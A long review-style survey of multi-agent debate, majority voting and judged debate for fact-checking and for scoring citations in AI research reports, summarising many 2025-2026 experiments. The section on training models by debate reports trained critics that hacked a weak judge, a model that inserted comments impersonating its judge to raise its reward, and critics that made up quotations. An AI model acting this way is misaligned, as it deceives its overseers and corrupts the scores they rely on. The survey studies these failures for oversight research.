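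A new query can help agents settle a claim. In one example, the agents could not settle how many runs the baseball player Mel Ott had batted in, because the first searches found only his statistics for single seasons. A later search for his career total found the figure, 1,860.

It is less clear that the agents needed to debate. Tool-MAD's advantage over two agents that both use the same tool might come mostly from having both kinds of evidence. Jeong and colleagues did not test a single agent with both tools; their single agent that could search had only the Wikipedia collection.

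Like other measures of support, the faithfulness score can't detect an outdated source, and the benchmark can be outdated too. For a claim about the Fort Myers police department, the web agent found that the police chief had recently died, which contradicted the claim. The benchmark's verdict was still "supported" because it predated the chief's death.

### What voting achieves without discussion

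A debate with three agents and three rounds produces nine answers, so a fair test compares it with a method that also uses nine, such as a majority vote. This is called an equal-budget comparison.

The vote is harder to beat than it might seem. Suppose each answer to a yes/no question has a 60% chance of being right and the nine answers are independent. The majority is right if at least five of the answers are, and the probability of that is

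$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{9-k}\approx 0.73$$

A debate that raised accuracy from 60% to 70% would improve on a single answer, but it would be less accurate than asking the model nine times and taking the most common answer.

Voting magnifies errors in the same way. If each answer has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of nine is right about 27% of the time. Independence also matters, because nine attempts are no better than one if a model always gives the same answer, and the previous sections described how often models repeat their mistakes. When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with fewer than half the votes, as long as it is the most common.

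### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue mathematically that discussion adds nothing on average. They model an agent's belief as a number of points for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the points. After each round, the agent adds one point for every answer it has read, including its own.

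Let A be an agent's total points, p the right answer's share of them, and n the number of answers the agent reads. If every agent has the same p, then on average np of those answers are right, so the expected share after the round is

$$\frac{Ap+np}{A+n}=p$$

The expected share is the same as before. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Any one debate can move towards the right answer or away from it, but these movements average out to zero.

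Suppose three agents each start with three points for 1981, the right year, and two for 1983, so each has a 60% chance of answering 1981. Each answer then adds one point for that year to every agent's count. Their belief in 1981 rises to 6/8, or 75%, if all three answer 1981, and falls to 3/8, or 37.5%, if none do. The average over all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is, remains 60%.

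In this example, debate slightly lowers the accuracy of the final majority vote, from 64.8% to 64.2%, because the three agents share whatever error the first round produced once they have read one another's answers. The debate uses six answers, while a majority vote among only five independent answers would be right 68.3% of the time.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The agents start with the same beliefs.
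- They all read every answer from the previous round and update at the same time.
- They count answers and take no account of the reasons.

The last assumption is the easiest to dispute, since a debate is meant to give good arguments more influence than bad ones. The other two can also fail. For example, if each agent reads only its neighbours' answers, individual beliefs need not follow the rule. If the agents differ but all read one another's answers, the rule can still hold for the group's combined belief, provided every agent has the same total number of points.

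Choi and colleagues tested debate with groups of five agents on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for one agent, 73.8% for the best version of debate and 76.9% for a vote on the agents' first answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The vote was more accurate with both models even though it used fewer answers than the debates.

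The agents' average accuracy stayed roughly level from round to round on most sets, as the theory predicts. Exceptions included formal logic, where Qwen's accuracy fell from 49% to 40% over five rounds.

Choi and colleagues attribute some earlier findings that debate beat voting to the programs that extracted the final answer from each response. With the program from the original debate study, debate scored 75.3% on a set of school mathematics problems and voting scored 67.0%. When they told the agents to write their answers in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%. The earlier program had apparently been marking correct answers wrong, more often for the first answers than for the debated ones.

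### Nine answers each

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, September 2026) reports the largest equal-budget test among these studies. It covers 23 open models, most of them small, ranging from 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. The test compares a three-round debate among three agents against a majority vote on nine independent answers from the same model.

| Questions | One answer | Debate | Nine votes |
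|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic subjects | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Average | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Debate gained four points over a single answer, but voting gained slightly more. The only significant difference between debate and voting was on common-sense questions, where voting did better. The two methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long because the agents had to read one another's responses.

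Giving the agents different personalities lowered average accuracy to 81.9%. Ferreira and colleagues wrote 50 unusual personalities, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and chose the most varied team for each model. Teams with nearly identical personalities did even worse, so the drop seems to come from playing a role at all.

The researchers also found a technical fault that can make debate look worse than it is. The transcript grows with every round, and for five models it sometimes filled the context window, so the agents returned empty answers, which were counted as wrong. In one set of comparisons, debate trailed voting by 1.8 points before the researchers fixed the fault and by less than 0.1 afterwards. Other studies that report worse results for debate may have the same fault, especially if they used models that reason at length.

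In one task, which was closer to checking factual text, the models wrote biographies of 40 computer scientists, and a panel of other models compared each claim with a reference article. Of the claims the article could settle, 54.6% were correct for a single agent, 55.6% for debate and 64.6% for nine independent biographies. The last figure overstates the benefit, because it pools the claims from all nine biographies without producing one text a reader could use. Still, reading other agents' biographies evidently did little to make the claims more accurate.

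### Giving up a right answer

Debate can also lower accuracy. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. On common-sense questions, accuracy fell after debate for all ten groups. Across three sets of questions, it fell in 21 of 30 comparisons, though many of the changes were small. The largest drop, from 40% to 28%, was on academic questions in a group of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents.

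Agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent had given it, which suggests conformity. Wynn and colleagues told the agents they would earn a payoff for each correct answer, but this did not reliably reduce the harmful changes.

In contrast, Ferreira and colleagues found that debating agents corrected an answer in 7.6% of cases and spoiled one in 4.0%. The difference may be due to the models, since Wynn and colleagues used only three, two of them weak by the newer study's standards. Both results could hold even if debate is no better than voting, because a vote can also outweigh the errors that a debate corrects.

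Conformity makes agreement between fact-checking agents weaker evidence after a debate than before it. If three agents reach the same verdict independently, a reader has some reason to trust it. But when two of them adopt the verdict after reading the third's response, the three verdicts may be little stronger evidence than one. A system that reports how many agents agreed should therefore keep their first answers.

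### When discussion recovers a right answer

A debate can beat a vote if the right answer starts out in the minority and the agents recognise it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, turn this into a formula for the change in accuracy compared with a vote on the first answers:

$$\text{gain}=hr+mi-vd$$

Here v is the share of questions that the vote gets right, and d is the share of those that the debate changes to a wrong answer. For a share h of the questions, the vote is wrong but at least one agent has the right answer, and the debate corrects a share r of those. For a share m, no agent has the right answer at first, and the debate finds it for a share i of those.

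Suppose the vote gets 60 out of 100 questions right. On another 20, one agent has the right answer but is outvoted, and on the last 20, no agent has it. If the debate corrects 8 of the outvoted answers, finds 1 answer that no agent had, and turns 3 of the 60 right answers wrong, it gains 6 questions overall, but if it turns 9 right answers wrong, it gains none.

The vote in this formula uses only the first answers, so a positive gain does not show that debate would beat a larger vote. In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues also reported how debate compared with a larger vote for two small models, on mathematics, science and academic questions. They tested four agents debating for three rounds against a vote on 20 independent answers, which they treat as a matched budget. Debate scored 74.8% against the vote's 71.6% with Qwen3-4B, and 60.1% against 58.2% with OLMo-3-7B.

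These averages depend heavily on a few small sets of questions. Qwen's biggest improvement was on 60 questions about morality, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. Without that set, its lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. The comparison also used a single random seed, so it does not show how much the results would vary between runs.

The evidence that agents respond to reasons is more persuasive. Zhao and colleagues took debates in which some agents were right and others wrong. They removed the stated answers from a correct and an incorrect explanation, matched the two for length, and showed them to an agent. The correct explanation moved the agent further towards the right answer than the incorrect one did, for both models and both question sets tested. This conflicts with the assumption that agents merely count answers, so the martingale result can't fully describe these debates.

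Conformity can cancel out this advantage. In one test with 300 questions, at least one of four Qwen agents had the right answer to 84% of the questions at the start. After five rounds, that share had fallen to 76%. The accuracy of the agents' vote rose from 72% to 76% over the same period, but by the end no right answers remained in the minority for further discussion to recover.

More varied agents can help by bringing more right answers into the debate. Zhao and colleagues made many slightly altered copies of each model and picked four that tended to get different questions right. Over five runs, this raised average accuracy by 1.0 to 2.0 points compared with ordinary debate. In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for single-model teams. But across 80 teams, a vote on nine answers from the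 same mixture of models scored 89.4%, compared with 88.4% for debate. A developer with access to several models would probably benefit from using them all, but could have them vote instead of debate.

*MADIAVE* (2025) also reports that debate helps on a different kind of task. It uses text and a picture to infer product features that a shop's listing does not state, and finds that a few rounds of debate improve accuracy. An improvement over the agents' first answers does not by itself show that debate would beat a vote with the same number of calls.

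### Votes on the same evidence

Most of these equal-budget tests use questions that a model answers by reasoning or from general knowledge. Checking a claim against documents is different because the agents can have different information. If two agents have each read a different coral survey, taking nine votes from the first agent will not add any findings from the second survey.

Debate is only one way to share that information. A system could also put both surveys in a single prompt, ask nine times and take a vote. Or it could have a separate agent summarise each document and pass the summaries to an aggregator, as MADAM-RAG does in its first round. The main comparisons for MADAM-RAG and Tool-MAD include neither a vote on the same documents nor a single agent with the same number of calls. Their results therefore support collecting varied evidence and reading it separately, but they don't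 show how much the later rounds of discussion add.

A fairer test would give both methods the same claims, the same documents and the same number of tokens. It would also need to count searches, because an agent that searches again in each round can find a document that the voters never saw. If debate did better under those conditions, the researchers could give the voters the documents from all the rounds and see whether the advantage remained.

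## Two sides arguing before a judge

In peer debate, an agent may give up a right answer because the others disagree with it. Judged debate avoids this by assigning two agents to opposite sides and leaving the verdict to a separate judge, which can be a person or a model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people can't check directly. Their argument has three premises:

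1. A false claim is harder to defend than to expose.
2. An opponent has a reason to expose it, because doing so wins the debate.
3. The judge can recognise the exposure, even if the judge would not have found the error alone.

If all three hold, true claims should usually win, and agents trained to win should learn to defend them. The two sides can also narrow a hard question to smaller claims the judge can check, as Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) explain in *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*.

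Suppose two agents debate whether the Great Barrier Reef has lost half its coral since 1995. One defends the claim with source B. The other points out that B describes a 2017 survey, then quotes a newer one that found much of the coral had grown back. Even a judge who knows nothing about coral can see that the newer survey is better evidence about the reef today.

Any of the premises can fail. If neither agent can find the newer survey, the false claim is easy to defend. An opponent also wins by defeating a true claim, so it has a reason to invent faults. And a judge may accept a confident objection without looking at the source.

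Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single agent argues for one answer and the judge can often ask questions. In most studies, the consultant argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time. Every debate, by contrast, includes an agent arguing for the right answer.

### DebateCV: both sides argue from the same evidence

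*Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies judged debate to fact-checking. Its system, DebateCV, imitates meetings at the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, where staff challenge one another's verdicts. It was designed to prevent errors like one made by a leading single-model system, which rejected the claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas. That system relied on a 2008 figure of 36%, although it had also retrieved newer evidence that gave 52%.

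DebateCV works as follows:

1. Two debaters receive the claim and the same evidence. The affirmative debater argues that the claim is true.
2. The negative debater replies with evidence against the claim, doubts about whether the evidence is sufficient, or a different explanation of it.
3. A moderator summarises both sides and lists the points they still disagree on.
4. If the arguments and disagreements have stopped changing, the moderator ends the debate. Otherwise, there is another round.
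5. The moderator gives a verdict with reasons.

One claim was that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed as a US Supreme Court justice on 26 October 2020. A single model classified the evidence as conflicting because some sources mentioned 27 October. In the debate, the negative debater used the later date to attack the claim, but the moderator recognised that 27 October was the day Barrett took up the post and accepted the claim.

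The moderator was the weakest part of the system at first. With Llama 3.1 8B in that role, it wrongly chose the verdict for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence 26.2% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the same model working alone. He and colleagues suspect that it was avoiding a verdict that contradicted either debater. They trained it on debates about 3,068 claims from AVeriTeC, the collection of professionally checked claims, in two steps:

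1. For the 2,148 claims where the untrained moderator had reached the right verdict, the model learned to imitate its responses.
2. For the other 920, another model received the right verdict and wrote reasons for it based on the debate. Training then made this corrected response more likely and the original response less likely.

Afterwards, the moderator wrongly chose that verdict only 1.5% of the time. The table shows accuracy on 500 other AVeriTeC claims. GPT-4o-mini played both debaters.

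| Method | Model giving the verdict | Evidence selected by people | Evidence retrieved by a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | GPT-4o | 64.2% | 52.2% |
| Vote among three agents | GPT-4o | 71.2% | 54.4% |
| Two agents cooperating | GPT-4o | 75.2% | 57.0% |
| Debate, untrained moderator | GPT-4o | 75.8% | 57.4% |
| One fine-tuned model | Llama 3.1 8B | 80.4% | 70.2% |
| Debate, moderator after step 1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 67.2% |
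| Debate, moderator after both steps | Llama 3.1 8B | 83.4% | 72.0% |

The full system beat the fine-tuned single model by 3.0 points with human-selected evidence and by 1.8 points with retrieved evidence. These figures come from the July 2025 version of the paper, which He and colleagues revised that December.

The debate itself probably did not produce these gains. The single model had training similar to step 1 but nothing like step 2. After step 1 alone, the debate system was 0.8 points ahead of the single model with evidence selected by people and 3.0 points behind with retrieved evidence. A single model trained in both ways might therefore do just as well. The trained moderator was also right about 65.0% of claims when no agent had any evidence, so it could evidently judge many claims from their wording or from background knowledge.

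The untrained systems allow a comparison between debate and a vote on the same evidence, which the MADAM-RAG and Tool-MAD experiments lacked. Debate won by 4.6 and 3.0 points. It processed about 40% more input than the vote, although it cost less because the debaters used a smaller model. But two cooperating GPT-4o agents did almost as well as the debate, so discussing the evidence may have mattered more than taking opposite sides.

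### Searching again during the debate

DebateCV's debaters can't search for new evidence, so they can't find a missing survey. *Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate* (Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues, 2026) describes PROClaim, a system in which the two sides add evidence as they argue. It treats a claim about COVID-19 as a court case, with one agent arguing for it and another against it. In each round, both agents identify a gap in the evidence and propose a search. A presiding agent refines the query, and the system admits only documents that differ enough from those it already has. Either side can also ask for an expert witness, which is another model given a suitable role.

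The two agents then swap sides and repeat the whole debate. If an agent contradicts its reasoning from the first debate, the system assigns the verdict lower confidence. Three judges running on different models vote on the outcome.

PROClaim's accuracy was 81.7%, 10.0 points higher than that of an ordinary debate. Without the new searches, its accuracy fell by 7.5 points, but the judges agreed with one another more often, apparently because they all lacked the same evidence.

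Two details make the accuracy figure hard to interpret. Three runs of the system scored 95.0%, 81.7% and 79.0%, a wider spread than the gains Chowdhury and colleagues report. They also counted a claim as supported when the judges found the evidence inconclusive, reasoning that the claim had survived the trial. That is a mistake under the definition of support used for citations, because a source that leaves a question open doesn't support either answer.

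Debate-Augmented RAG (DRAG), which Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination*, holds its first debate before anyone answers the question:

1. One agent argues that the current search queries have found enough. A challenger argues for dropping some queries or adding others. A judge chooses between them, and the process repeats for up to three rounds.
2. The first agent answers from the retrieved passages, while the challenger answers from memory. Each reads the other's answer and revises its own.
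3. A judge picks the better final answer.

The challenger doesn't see the passages because two agents that read the same misleading passage might both accept it. In the reef example, the first debate could reveal that all the queries are about coral loss and none are about recovery.

Hu and colleagues tested the system with Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from each dataset. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

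| Questions | Ordinary retrieval | DRAG without the first debate | Full DRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA (combining facts) | 14.8 | 26.0 | 28.8 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 25.8 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| PopQA (single facts) | 37.6 | 37.6 | 38.6 |
| TriviaQA (single facts) | 60.8 | 60.4 | 60.8 |
| Natural Questions (single facts) | 38.2 | 34.4 | 36.8 |

DRAG helped mainly with questions that combine several facts, where it also beat every competing retrieval method. Most of that improvement came from the debate over the answer, while debating the searches added 0.4 to 2.8 points. On questions about single facts, debate made little difference or made the results worse, which Hu and colleagues attribute to agents drifting from the question. A full run can take about 16 model calls, but the experiment did not compare DRAG with a vote among that many answers based on the same passages.

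### When the judge cannot see the source

Early experiments on judged debate often gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. They used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. The debaters could read the passage and argued for different answers, while the judge saw only the question, the answers and whatever the debaters quoted.

Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one or two turns of debate did not make people significantly more accurate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped weaker models judge the answers of stronger ones, and that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. In their experiments, a program marked whether each quotation matched the passage, so the judge could tell real quotations from invented ones. A debater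 could still quote a real sentence misleadingly, but its opponent could then quote the next sentence.

A debater is clearly useful when the judge can't otherwise access the text, but a verifier checking a citation can usually read the source itself. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested something closer to this case in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), which covered mathematics, coding and logic as well as reading. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank when the judge could see everything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) infer that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge evaluate it.

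A long source falls somewhere between these cases. A verifier may have a 200-page report in its prompt and still overlook the one paragraph that limits a claim to shallow reefs. A debater who quotes that paragraph does much the same job as the debaters who quoted a hidden passage.

### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues also ran their own experiment, published in May 2026, in which the judge could see both the problem and the proposed answer. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem. A second copy of the same model, the critic, decided whether it agreed with the answer. The two then argued their positions for two rounds, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct.

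For comparison, they used open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer and there is no critic. This is fairer than ordinary consultancy because the proposer never has to argue for an answer it would not have chosen. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 visual logic puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that a program can check.

The table shows how much debate changed the judge's macro-F1, in percentage points. The last two columns show how often, in a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge worked through the problem itself.

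| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change with debate | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

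Debate improved the judgments of the first three pairs and made no significant difference to the other two. Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that separate the groups. First, the critic had to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the answer. In the other two pairs, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this. Second, the judge had to treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. The judges in those two pairs often only summarised what the critic had written.

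Debate helped the three successful judges mostly by reducing the share of wrong answers they accepted, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same. On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap with debate, so the extra computation alone does not explain the improvement there.

The rebuttals added almost nothing. When Elasky and colleagues removed them and showed judges only the answer and the critic's opening position, the successful judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. A system can therefore get the benefit of a full debate from one independent critique, which takes much less computation.

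Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, especially since both conditions held in the same three pairs and failed in the same two. The gain also depended on the prompt, falling from 14.0 points to 7.3 for the large Qwen pair when the prompt was simpler. In June, the team extended the work to mathematics in *When Does Debate Help a Weak Judge?* (2026) and gave a somewhat different explanation, that debate helps once the judge is capable enough. Either explanation would be easy to test before using debate in a real system, by measuring how well the critic and judge each do alone and whether the judge checks what the critic writes.

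It is unclear whether the results apply to citations. A critic of a computer program can give an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can work through it. The judge has no equivalent test when a critic objects that a survey of shallow reefs can't support a claim about the whole Great Barrier Reef, because that is a question of interpretation.

### People as judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Half of the participants held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical of those views. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources. Participants judged a claim, went through three rounds in which they could ask questions, and then judged it again. The debate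 and consultancy formats had 448 sessions each.

| Participants | Debate: accuracy before and after | Consultancy: accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

People were about 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Among sceptical participants the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. Debate also gave people a more realistic sense of how likely they were to be right, although they were still overconfident.

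Much of the 10-point difference arose because the consultant misled people. It argued for an assigned answer, which was often wrong. When it disagreed with a person's initial answer, it changed their mind about half the time if they had been right and about three-quarters of the time if they had been wrong. A real assistant would presumably argue for the wrong answer less often, so the 6.9-point improvement over people's initial judgments is a better measure of what debate achieved, though it doesn't show whether people would have done as well by reading the sources themselves.

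A larger study from October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a bigger improvement. Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote pairs of true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology. One pair concerned whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or merely supported early research. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The researchers recruited 507 people for five versions of the experiment and balanced each version so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

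In the basic debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement but still only slightly better than guessing. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The percentages imply that only about 92 people took part in the basic debate and 80 in consultancy, so chance could also account for the nine-point difference between the final scores.

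Carro and colleagues also combined people's judgments. When several people read a debate and voted, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more. People did not become more accurate after discussing the debate with one another (63.0% before and 62.2% after), much like the AI agents that gained little from discussion beyond what a vote achieved.

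The results for model judges were mixed. These are their scores before and after reading a debate:

| Judge | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The contrast in the paper's title between people and models is partly due to their different initial accuracy. The models answered most questions correctly before the debate, so their accuracy had less room to rise than to fall. In another version, the researchers instructed the models to hold a true or false belief about the topic, which lowered their initial accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%, but Claude Sonnet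 4's fell from 52.3% to 50.8%. Some models therefore benefit from debate, but a developer would have to test the particular model used as the judge.

### When the verdict is wrong

A debate also produces a transcript, which a system can show to readers as an explanation of its verdict. In *Beyond Detection*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how such explanations affect what people believe. Their system, ED2D, has two teams of four agents argue over whether a news claim is true. The teams give opening statements and rebuttals, debate freely with evidence from Wikipedia, and make closing statements. A panel of judge agents then scores both teams on factuality, source reliability, reasoning, clarity and ethics. The two teams' scores on each criterion add up to seven, so the result can't be a tie.

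Han and colleagues tested ED2D on 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes covered in the first half of 2025. With GPT-4o in every role, it classified 77.9% of them correctly. The same debate without evidence scored 74.1%, and a simpler two-agent debate with evidence scored 70.7%. RoBERTa, a much older and smaller classifier, scored 75.3% after fine-tuning.

The researchers then asked 200 people to judge 20 claims each. Half the participants saw claims on which ED2D's verdict was right, and the other half saw claims on which it was wrong. Within each half, groups of 25 received no explanation, ED2D's explanation, the Snopes article, or both. The researchers warned everyone that some explanations might come from an AI system and be unreliable, and they paid bonuses for correct answers. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly.

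| Explanation shown | ED2D right: false claims | ED2D right: true claims | ED2D wrong: false claims | ED2D wrong: true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 67.4% | 59.6% | 68.8% |
| ED2D | 80.4% | 81.2% | 42.0% | 52.0% |
| Snopes | 85.6% | 88.8% | 81.2% | 82.8% |
| Both | 88.0% | 92.4% | 68.0% | 75.6% |

ED2D's explanations were nearly as useful as those of professional fact-checkers when it was right. When it was wrong, people did worse than with no help and were more willing to share false claims. Adding the Snopes article only partly offset this. People who saw both explanations were 13 points less accurate on false claims and 7 points less accurate on true ones than people who saw Snopes alone.

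These figures make it possible to estimate how accurate such a system has to be before it helps readers overall. Averaged over true and false claims, ED2D's explanation raised people's accuracy by 15.3 points when its verdict was right and lowered it by 17.2 points when it was wrong. If p is the share of verdicts that are right, the average gain in points is

$$15.3\,p-17.2\,(1-p)$$

This is positive when p is above about 53%. At ED2D's accuracy of 77.9%, the gain would average about 8 points if the claims in the experiment were typical. But the system still does harm on the 22% of claims it gets wrong, and a reader can't tell from the transcript which claims those are. Showing the sources next to the transcript would at least let the reader check it against them.

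### Training models by debate

Most of these systems use debate to judge a finished claim, but Irving and colleagues proposed it as a training method. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model to argue about hidden passages. Its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and judges became more accurate as the debaters improved. Training a consultant to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy.

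More recent work has trained models on mathematics problems, with one model proposing a solution, a critic attacking it and a weaker model judging. Wells and colleagues found that the proposer's solutions became more accurate over training, but the judge became less reliable, increasingly rejecting correct solutions. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a longer version of the debate, it first agreed that a solution looked right, then denounced it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. These results come from a single training run for each setup.

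Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had more success at Google DeepMind. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the smaller Flash Lite as the judge. When the model had to convince the judge without an opponent, its scores kept rising while the accuracy of its answers fell. It had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. With an opposing critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%, and stayed there. Accuracy reached 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers instead of the judge's scores.

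This matters most for tasks without an answer key, such as summarising long documents, where developers can't see accuracy falling and so don't know when to stop. But Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The limit also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, imitated training with less compute by sampling many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. Kenton and colleagues summarise the result as showing that having a critic helps, but optimising it adds little.

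Instructions to be honest had little lasting effect. Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely did by the end, because training rewarded it only for defeating the solution. When they weakened the judge further, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution it was attacking. A program that checks quotations against the text would catch those, as it did in the hidden-passage debates, but it would not catch the critic's false claim that the proposer had misread the question.

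## How well the citations in AI research reports hold up

OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and other companies offer deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. A single report can contain hundreds of claims. Most experiments in earlier sections used short answers or claims the researchers had chosen in advance. To score a whole report, a program also has to work out which statement each citation covers and fetch the cited pages, which may have moved or gone behind a paywall.

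### How DeepResearch Bench scores a report

The usual starting point is the method that Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, applied to 100 research tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. Specialists in 22 fields wrote the tasks. The benchmark grades the quality of the report separately from its citations, which it scores in five steps:

1. A language model lists each statement in the report with the web address cited for it.
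2. If several statements give the same fact and cite the same page, it keeps only one.
3. A program fetches the text of each page.
4. The model decides whether the page gives enough evidence for the statement, yes or no.
5. A program calculates the scores.

If the report for task t has N_u different statement-address pairs, and the pages support N_s of them, its citation accuracy is

$$\text{Acc}_t=\frac{N_{s}}{N_{u}}$$

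or 0 if it has no citations. The faulty reef sentence gives two pairs, of which only the coral one has support, so its accuracy is 1/2. The benchmark averages this over all tasks and also reports the average number of supported pairs per report.

The table shows results from April and May 2025. The last column is an estimate from the other two.

| Agent | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report | Unsupported citations per report |
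|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 | about 3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6% | 8.2 | about 2 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 | about 25 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 | about 12 |

These agents are out of date, but the table shows why citation accuracy should be reported alongside the number of citations. A Gemini report had more than three times as many good citations as a Perplexity report, and about eight times as many bad ones.

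In a check of 100 random pairs, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with people on 96% of the pairs they considered supported and 92% of those they did not. Most pairs have support, so the 92% is probably based on very few pairs.

Citation accuracy also leaves out uncited statements. Suppose a report has 100 factual sentences, of which 60 have one citation each, and 48 of those citations support their sentences. Its citation accuracy is 80%, but its citation recall, which includes the uncited sentences, is 48%. Deleting the 12 bad citations and keeping the sentences would raise accuracy to 100%, but recall would stay at 48%.

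### Working links and weaker support

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) gave a harsher assessment of newer models. Its authors work at PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), the accounting and consulting firm where Leung and colleagues compared citation verifiers. Fourteen models wrote reports on questions from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find. A program used the reports' formatting to match sentences with citations, then checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. A language model judged the last two.

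| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

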